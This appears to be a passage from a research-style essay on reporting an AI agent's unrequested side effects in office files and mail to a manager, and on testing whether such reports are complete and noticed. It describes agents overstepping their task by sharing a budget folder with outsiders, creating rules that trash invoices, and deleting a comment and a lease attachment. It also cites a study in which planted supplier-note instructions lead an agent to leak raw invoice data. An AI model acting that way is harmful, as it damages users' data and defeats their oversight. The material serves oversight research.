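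A change report can group differences if one action caused them and one action would reverse them. The 213 permission entries become line 1, and the 60 cells without validation become line 4. The changes on lines 4 and 6 may both result from the agent saving the workbook, but they stay separate because the manager might want to restore the validation and leave the tab visible.

A group's heading should describe its most serious effect. "The agent created three mail rules" is accurate, but the manager could easily mistake it for part of the newsletter clean-up. Line 2 starts with the lost invoices because they are the reason to read it. If the Budget folder contained a payroll file, line 1 should name it, because "212 files" doesn't show that one of them is sensitive.

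### Putting the lines in order

The order depends on who is affected, whether the effect continues after the task and whether the manager can undo it:

| Line | Who is affected | Does the effect continue? | Can the manager undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared folder | People outside the office | Yes, until someone removes the group | The access, but not what people have read |
| 2. Mail rules | The manager and a supplier | Yes, with each matching message | Yes, fully if no mail has arrived |
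| 3. Missing comment | The reviewer and anyone who relies on the memo | Yes, and the memo may go out today | Yes |
| 4. Status column | Everyone who edits the workbook | Yes, with each new entry | Yes, apart from mistakes already typed |
| 5. Missing attachment | The manager | The file stays missing, but waiting adds little harm | No |
| 6. Visible tab | Everyone who opens the workbook | Yes, but with little harm | Yes |

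A change that nobody can undo is serious, but it shouldn't go at the top for that reason alone. The lease is the only item the manager can't restore, but reading about it an hour later makes little difference. The shared folder should come before it because the longer the folder stays shared, the more time people have to open the files. The comment comes before the status column because the memo could reach the auditor that afternoon, while a misspelt status may not appear for weeks.

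A few broad levels, such as "today" and "later", suit each line better than a precise risk score, which would be hard to defend because even reversibility is a matter of judgment. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample with AI help and gave 148 ratings. Only 75 matched the original class, and 67 put the tool in a class harder to undo. Much of the difference came from assumptions, such as whether someone outside might see the change. Only one co-author did this review, so it doesn't measure how often independent people would agree.

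### Describing the effect instead of the setting

The raw differences use the software's vocabulary, which the manager has no reason to know:

| Recorded difference | Line in the report |
|---|---|
| Permission added: group, reader, inherited by 212 items | People at the auditor's firm can open all 212 files in the Budget folder |
| Filter added: "unsubscribe", move to trash | Future invoices from Northgate Supplies will go to the trash |
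| Comment thread deleted, status unresolved | A reviewer's question is missing from the covering memo |
| List validation removed from 60 cells | The status column now accepts misspelt entries |
| Attachment count changed from 1 to 0 | The file signed-lease.pdf is missing from a message your landlord sent last year |
| Sheet state changed from hidden to visible | The "Lists" tab is now visible |

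Schaub (2019) argues in slides on privacy notices that a notice should be relevant, understandable and actionable, and links understanding to reading level, length and level of abstraction. "Sharing settings changed" is short and easy to read, but too abstract to act on. Line 1 shows who can do what with which files, and has a button the manager can use to respond.

The verbs should match the evidence. Line 1 uses "can open" because the program can detect the access but not whether anyone used it. Line 2 uses "will" because every Northgate invoice contains an unsubscribe link. For the other messages, the report gives only what the replay on past mail found, with the period and the total. If only some of the supplier's invoices contained the link, the heading should use "may".

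The report also leaves out why the agent made each change. Tam and Greenberg note that computers can't reliably work out the motives behind an edit. The agent may have removed the lease to save space, but neither the snapshots nor the log can show that, and giving a plausible reason could make the manager less likely to question the change.

### What undo can't reverse

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring something exactly. The earlier state must be fully recorded, the person must be able to restore it alone, and nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the change. The memo meets all three if only the office has seen it. The lease fails the first because the program saved its name but not a copy. The shared folder fails the third as soon as one of the auditor's colleagues opens a file.

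*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing undo by its consequences, and points out that cancelling an agent's action doesn't remove data someone has already copied. Similarly, deleting a forwarding rule stops future messages from being forwarded, but the recipient keeps the copies already sent. When an action can't be undone, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling the user and offering the best alternative, such as a follow-up to an email sent by mistake. Line 5 therefore has a button for asking the landlord for a copy.

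An undo button can also erase good work done after the change it reverses. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit text files, added a later edit by someone else, and then tried three ways of reversing the first edit. Restoring the whole earlier file erased the later work in all eight cases. The second method checked whether the file had changed again and stopped without restoring anything. The third compared the original, the program's version and the latest version. It removed only the program's edit in the four cases where the later edit was in another paragraph, and stopped in the four where both edits were on the same line.

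Restoring the earlier version of the manager's workbook would delete the 24 new March figures, so the buttons in lines 4 and 6 each reverse only one setting. The button in line 3 can restore the whole memo, but the program should check again for later edits when the manager clicks it.

The button in line 1 has to share the workbook with the auditor before it removes the group, or the auditor loses access between the two steps. Afterwards, the program should take another snapshot and confirm that the auditor can open the workbook and that the group can no longer open the folder.

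Few systems offer this kind of repair. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents that keep memory and state between tasks, found some way of returning to an earlier state in only 27 of 435 works. Ways to reverse effects outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion, were even rarer.

People use undo when they can find it. Yang and colleagues compared TaskVM with a chat interface in a study with 37 participants. TaskVM previews what going back would restore and marks effects it can't reverse automatically. Eleven participants went back at least once with TaskVM, and two did with the chat interface. With TaskVM, they mostly went back in tasks that hadn't called for an undo.

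### "Checked, no change" and "not checked"

If a report doesn't mention mail forwarding, the manager can't tell whether the setting stayed the same or the program never checked it. The report therefore needs one list of what the program compared and another of what it couldn't inspect. The second list should include things the agent could have changed and facts that affect a reported change, along with who can check each one.

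For example, only the auditor can supply the number of people in the group. That number is still useful after the manager has removed the group, because it shows how many people may have read or downloaded files.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people check an agent's answers to research questions. One design listed the requirements an answer had to meet, and a participant ranked it first because it showed what the agent could not find. The final version marked each requirement with a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the result was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

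Green check marks can also mislead. One participant complained that they made the system look completely certain, and the researchers suspect that incorrect check marks contributed to false confidence. In an earlier test, the agent logged that it had put three items in a shopping cart, and the participant believed it, although the cart contained only two.

A change report based on snapshots avoids that mistake, but "no change" still applies only to the settings and times the program compared. The times at the bottom of the manager's report make this clear. "No other changes" would be too strong, and a green banner would be wrong while the program hasn't checked who can read the mailbox. A change the program can't interpret belongs under "Not requested", with its effect marked as unknown.

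### A full list or a short one

The best argument for a full list is that no program can account for everything that matters to a particular office. Whoever writes a ranking decides which changes the manager can question. A ranking by the number of people affected, for example, might leave out the signed lease, and the manager wouldn't notice the omission.

Tam and Greenberg describe a missed change that caused a public controversy in the Canadian town of Canmore. Developers revised their plan for a housing development, adding a gate to the main entrance. The town's administrators approved the revised plan without noticing the gate, and the oversight came to light only after the gate had been built.

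The gate was in the plan, but the administrators explained that it was a small detail in a complex drawing with many other changes. This is the best argument for a short list. The "unsubscribe" rule is one of 342 differences, and a list sorted by type could put it after 213 permission entries.

Participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found the agent's step-by-step record long and repetitive, and missed small but important errors. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports that users wanted different amounts of detail, but the interfaces gave everyone the same long logs. Research reviewed in *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) found that people also routinely ignore privacy notices and security warnings.

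A layered report is meant to satisfy both sides by putting a short list first and the complete list behind it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a similar design with 12 people. It summarised the requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each one to the evidence. They compared it with an interface that showed the full record of steps and the final answer.

Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the layered design and 271 with the other. Overall accuracy was 77% with the layered design and 73% with the other, which the researchers didn't consider a meaningful difference. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the layered design, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

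Yang and colleagues found a similar gap between trust and performance. Participants rated their trust at 5.5 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.4 with the chat interface, but at the scripted decision point they made the correct intervention in 12 of 35 cases with each. Neither experiment tested a report of hidden changes, but both suggest that a clear first page can make people feel they have checked more thoroughly than they have.

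Sabouri and colleagues argue that people should take part while the agent works instead of reviewing the result afterwards. They compared Pista, which pauses at each step, with an agent that edits the spreadsheet and then summarises its work. The 16 participants explained the agent's work in more detail with Pista and found slightly more problems, 2.1 per session compared with 1.75 for the other agent. They completed about half of the requirements with both.

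Following each step also takes time the manager hoped to save. And it may not reveal a change that isn't a separate step, such as validation that disappears when the agent saves the file.

The layered report is still the better choice for the manager, but its ranking could be wrong, so some changes should always appear on the first page whatever their rank: new access for outsiders, rules that affect future mail, and deletions without a copy. The complete list should also account for every difference, so that the 63 requested and 279 remaining ones add up to 342. If a program silently drops a category, the total won't match.

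### Where and when to show it

The same information can reach people in several places:

| Placement | Works well for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Summary at the end of the task | Every kind of change, before the effects build up | The manager may have moved on to other work |
| Marker in the document or inbox | Colleagues who use the changed item | People see it only if they open the item |
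| Before-and-after view of what an outsider sees | Changes in access | Doesn't show mail rules or missing validation |
| Later reminder | Rules and access that remain in force | Harm may already have occurred |
| Notice to other people affected | Lost comments and lost access | It can draw attention to files they shouldn't see |

The summary should be the main report because the manager doesn't have to search for it. Tam and Greenberg describe TeamWave, a system of shared online rooms where people had to enter each room and look around to see whether anything had changed. They missed changes, became reluctant to leave urgent information there and used email to keep each other informed. *Sidekick* (2026) proposes a design for people who do other work while an agent operates their computer. The design includes a summary for when the user returns and colours that show how serious a problem is.

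Markers in the document or inbox help people who never see the manager's summary. According to *Show Me Your Prompts!* (2026), the AI writing tools in Google Docs and in Overleaf, an online editor, don't show collaborators when someone is using AI or which text it wrote. A note above the status column could warn colleagues that the column currently accepts any text. The inbox could show a similar note about the new mail rules, with a link to the full line in the report. The markers should disappear once the manager has dealt with the change, or old warnings will pile up.

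An outsider view would show the manager the Budget folder as one of the auditor's colleagues sees it, with no files before the task and 212 afterwards. This may be easier to understand than a list of permissions, as long as it shows effective access.

If the manager keeps the mail rules, a reminder two weeks later is useful. At the rate in the replay, the rules would have trashed about 15 messages by then, including a Northgate invoice, and the reminder could show the real messages while they are still in the trash. A reminder after every task would soon become easy to ignore, so the program should send one only when an unrequested effect is continuing or the manager hasn't responded to an urgent line.

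Other people may also need to hear about a change. The reviewer should learn that the agent deleted the comment and whether the manager has restored it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* adds that people affected by an agent need a way to dispute what it did that doesn't require access to the user's agent software. A notice can provide this by giving a reference number and the name of someone to contact.

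Notifying the auditor's colleagues is harder, because a message sent while the folder is still shared would tell them about 212 files they can open. The manager should remove the group's access first and then ask the auditor to have any downloaded copies deleted. The report can confirm that the access has ended, but not that the copies are gone.

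## Testing whether the report is complete and whether people notice

The manager's report lists all six unrequested changes, but we know there are six only because the office task is invented. With a real agent, nobody has a complete list to check the report against. The program may miss a change, or the manager may skim past one that it found. These failures have different causes and need separate tests. If the report contains 85% of unrequested changes and people deal with 60% of the ones they are shown, they deal with 51% overall. A better layout could raise that figure to 85% at most.

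### Planting changes and counting hits

A seeded change is one that a tester makes on purpose. The tester works on copies of ordinary files and in mailboxes set up for the test. After the first snapshot, the tester makes an edit that a user might request, adds a seeded change and takes the second snapshot. The report passes if it describes the seeded change correctly and lists it separately from the requested edit.

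Suppose a tester plants 40 changes, five each of eight kinds:

| Kind of change | Reported |
|---|---|
| New mail rule | 5 of 5 |
| File or folder shared | 5 of 5 |
| Attachment removed | 5 of 5 |
| Sheet or row hidden or revealed | 4 of 5 |
| Data validation removed | 5 of 5 |
| Formula replaced by a number | 5 of 5 |
| Comment deleted or resolved | 5 of 5 |
| Link given a new address under the same label | 0 of 5 |
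| All kinds | 34 of 40 |

The report caught 34 of 40, or 85%. Forty changes are a small sample, so the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. If *p* is the share caught, *n* the number planted and *z* = 1.96, the 95% interval (in a version known as the Wilson interval) is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

This gives 0.819 ± 0.110, or about 71% to 93%.

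The most useful result is that the report never caught a changed link address. An agent could redirect every link in a contract without the report listing any of them, but someone who saw only the 85% total might expect a few misses of every kind. The file reader is the likely cause, since most tools that extract text from Word files drop the addresses. Planting more links would only produce more misses until someone replaced the file reader. The total also depends on the mix of planted changes, and with ten mail rules and no links, the same program would have scored 39 of 40.

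Five changes of one kind are too few to show that the program handles that kind well. Catching all five gives an interval of 57% to 100% for the catch rate. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of one kind, the program would have to catch 29 out of 29, because 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. The 29 changes also have to differ, because deleting the same validation rule from 29 identical workbooks is in effect one test. The tester should vary the files and how each change is made, for example by removing the validation with a direct command in one workbook and saving another with a library that drops it.

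The tester also needs runs without a seeded change, to count false alarms. Nothing should change in some of these runs, while in others the agent makes only the requested edit or the software renumbers its stored text. Anything the reports from these runs list as unrequested is a false alarm.

When unrequested changes are rare, even a modest false alarm rate can produce more false warnings than correct ones. Suppose 4% of tasks include an unrequested change, and the report flags 85% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the others. In 1,000 tasks, it would give 34 correct warnings and 96 false ones, so only about 26% of its warnings would be correct.

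### Planted errors in OfficeEditBench

Wu and Wu tested OfficeEditBench's checking program with planted errors before using it to judge agents. For each of the 50 Easy tasks, they gave it a correct file, the unchanged original and a file with the correct edit plus an unrelated change. It accepted all 50 correct files and rejected the other 100. One rejected file had both requested updates right, but the researchers had also overwritten a cell on another sheet. The files with an unrelated change averaged 90 points out of 100, so a lenient pass mark would have accepted them.

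The program also rejected a file with text that only looked like a date and one with a typed value in place of a required formula. On the Hard tasks, it rejected all 12 files with errors such as an edit made in the wrong place or without approval.

Rejecting 50 of 50 gives an interval of 93% to 100% for the rejection rate, but only for errors like the ones the researchers planted. Wu and Wu caution that their reference answers and their checks may share assumptions. An office can reduce this problem by having someone other than the program's developer choose which changes to plant.

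Wu and Wu propose that two reviewers judge 72 sets of results without seeing the program's verdicts, so that the two can be compared. The sample would include results the program accepted, because reviewing only the rejected ones can't reveal what it wrongly accepted. They also suggest two collections of test files. One would contain harmless differences, such as an equivalent formula or renumbered identifiers. The other would contain files that keep every checked value but damage the document in some other way. Applied to a change report, the first collection would expose false alarms and the second would expose missed changes.

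### A grader that compares files

*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which one AI agent does a task, another grades it, and a third revises the instructions of both. The grader for spreadsheet tasks started without instructions. Its final instructions tell it to rely mainly on comparing the output workbook with the input cell by cell, to treat the agent's summary as a hypothesis, and to count damage to unrelated cells as a defect even when the requested edit is right.

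These instructions did not make the grader reliable. Gao and colleagues gave it pairs of workbooks, one correct and one wrong, and counted how often it scored the correct one higher, with half credit for a tie. The result was 71.9% without the instructions and 72.8% with them, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. An office that uses a language model to compare files should therefore test it with seeded changes, as it would any other program.

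The instructions for a second set of workbook tasks describe how formatting errors in the grader's replies left its lists of strengths and weaknesses empty. In one case the score was missing, and a workbook the grader had described as excellent received a middling default score. In a change report, the same fault could produce an empty list that looks like "no changes". The tester should make the comparison fail on purpose, for example by cutting the connection halfway through the second snapshot, and confirm that the report shows the failure.

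### An experiment with approval screens

The other test, whether people notice a change, needs human participants. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of presenting an agent's action to someone who has to approve it. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the user has to connect the file with an earlier step to see the problem.

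The 80 participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each used one of four screens to decide on six safe requests and six unsafe ones. The basic screen showed a short description of the action. The detailed screen added the exact values the agent would use, such as the file and the recipient. The log screen added the user's original restriction and a chronological list of all earlier events.

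The consequence screen contained the same facts as the log, rearranged. It showed the restriction word for word, the exact transfer, and a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Participants could open the events behind that statement. The screen didn't label the transfer a violation, so participants had to judge for themselves whether it was one.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension answers correct | Median time per decision |
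|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Detailed | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The last two rows are the best test of layout because the facts were identical. After statistical adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence screen (95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher), and comprehension was 5.1 points higher (−4.1 to 14.8). The time saved was about five seconds (0.1 to 11). Hossain and colleagues accept that the differences in unsafe approvals and comprehension could be zero, and they describe their analysis as exploratory because they hadn't registered it in advance.

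The study was too small to reliably detect a difference as large as the one in the table. That would take about 460 independent decisions about unsafe requests per screen, and the study had 120 per screen, six from each of 20 people.

Giving people the facts made a larger difference than arranging them. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 points lower with the log than with the basic screen, though decisions took more than twice as long. Approvals of safe requests also fell slightly from each screen to the next, so people may have become a little more reluctant to approve anything.

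The consequence screen didn't help when the violation depended on several linked steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. A change report may have the same problem when an agent makes a file accessible to a group by moving it into a folder the group can open. The report can state the result in one sentence, but the manager may need to see the steps to believe or correct it.

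Participants always saw accurate consequence statements. In a separate test, the program that would generate them identified 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alerts on 120 safe actions. Hossain and colleagues recommend a further study of whether people notice deliberately wrong summaries.

### What carries over to a report afterwards

The consequence screen and the manager's report both repeat the request, name the exact items and combine scattered facts into one effect. The comprehension result is the most relevant, because a reader has to understand an effect whether it is still to come or has already happened.

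The approval rates are a poor guide to how many lines of a report people would act on. An approval screen stops the agent until someone answers, but the manager can close a report unread. Participants knew that their job was to judge requests, half of which were unsafe, whereas the manager thinks the work is finished and will usually be right. Refusing a request also prevents the harm, while a report comes after the change.

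### Missing errors in finished work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking work an agent had already delivered. Thirty-six participants with at least basic Python skills used a programming agent whose code sometimes contained a silent defect, an error the supplied tests didn't catch. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

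Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. For 26 of these, the researchers could follow the whole process:

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

A change report would cover the first three stages by showing the user the evidence, but it can't guarantee the last two. In five tasks, participants had the evidence on their screens and didn't realise what it meant. They had produced that evidence themselves, so they were already looking for problems. A manager who receives a report without asking for it might overlook more.

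Participants' confidence did not reliably show whether they had found the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left it unfixed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking users whether they feel well informed is therefore a poor way to test a change report. The survey in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) asks people how easily they would notice different agent failures, so it measures what they expect to notice rather than what they would actually notice.

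People can also let a change through when it is in plain view. In an experiment from *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), an AI system replaced the cancellation letter that participants had asked for with a suspension letter. Of 60 participants, 45 sent the replacement and seven sent a cancellation letter. When the system wrote the letter they had asked for, 53 of 60 sent the cancellation. The researchers asked about participants' intentions only after the letters were sent, so some participants may have noticed the switch and accepted it.

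A record of the agent's steps can make a wrong result more convincing. In the second of their three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people summaries of finished tasks. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions. They often accepted a wrong answer because the steps seemed reasonable. The two designs were tested on different tasks, which may explain part of the gap, but the result still supports the layered report.

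### Repetition and habit

A change report appears after every task and usually contains nothing alarming, so people may stop reading it. Dissanayake and colleagues found signs that attention fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the silent defect. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the researchers call the result suggestive.

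*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by AI agents. Their approval rate was 14.5 percentage points higher in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. The code changes hadn't become smaller, and approval of code written by people fell over the same period. Approval rates alone don't show whether the reviewers grew careless or learned that the agents' work was usually good.

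*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of file damage, and problems with user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, users had automatic approval on, which some people choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

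Showing fewer prompts may not be enough to keep people attentive. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action separately, a second had an AI model review the actions, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

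People who set rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but their rate of blocking unrequested actions was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who approved each action. They had set most of their rules to "ask", and participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group. The three designs differed in several ways, so the smaller number of prompts may not be the reason for the lower blocking rate.

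*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work. People may dismiss lines in a report for the same reasons. If the manager closes ten sharing warnings in a row, the program shouldn't treat the eleventh as unwanted.

### An experiment with hidden office changes

None of these studies tested whether people notice hidden changes in finished office files or mailboxes. An experiment based on the manager's task could test this.

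The researchers would recruit non-technical office workers and give each a test account with a folder, a workbook and a mailbox. Over two weeks, each person would hand ten tasks to an agent. Everyone would get the same recorded agent runs, and so face the same changes. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) similarly used reproduced runs and asked participants whether the agent had succeeded. Asking this here would prompt people to look for problems, so the researchers should observe their behavior instead.

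One group would see only the agent's ordinary summary, a second would see the complete list of differences, and a third would see the layered report, which contains the same facts as the list. Comparing the second and third groups would isolate the effect of the layout, as in the approval study.

Only the second and ninth tasks would include unrequested changes. If people act on fewer of them in the ninth task than in the second, repetition is a likely cause. Half of the participants should get the two sets of changes in the opposite order, because some changes are much easier to spot than others. In the programming study, the share of defects that people fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

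The researchers would score seeing, understanding and acting separately:

| Change | Sees it | Understands it | Acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared folder | Mentions that the agent shared the folder | Knows that the auditor's colleagues can open the files | Removes the group and keeps the auditor's access to the workbook |
| Mail rules | Mentions the new rules | Predicts that the next Northgate invoice will go to the trash | Deletes the "unsubscribe" rule or adds an exception |
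| Status column | Mentions that the column changed | Knows that a misspelt status drops out of the totals | Restores the list of allowed statuses |

A final snapshot of each account would show what participants did. The researchers should wait until after the tenth task to ask what participants saw and understood, because asking earlier would teach them what to look for. The researchers should also count the requested changes that participants undo, because otherwise someone who reversed everything would get a perfect score.

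If 40% of people act on a change with the full list and 60% with the layered report, the experiment needs about 97 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Three groups would take about 290 people.

Another group could receive a layered report that omits one of the changes. If these participants find the missing change less often than people who saw only the agent's summary, the report has made them less likely to check for themselves.
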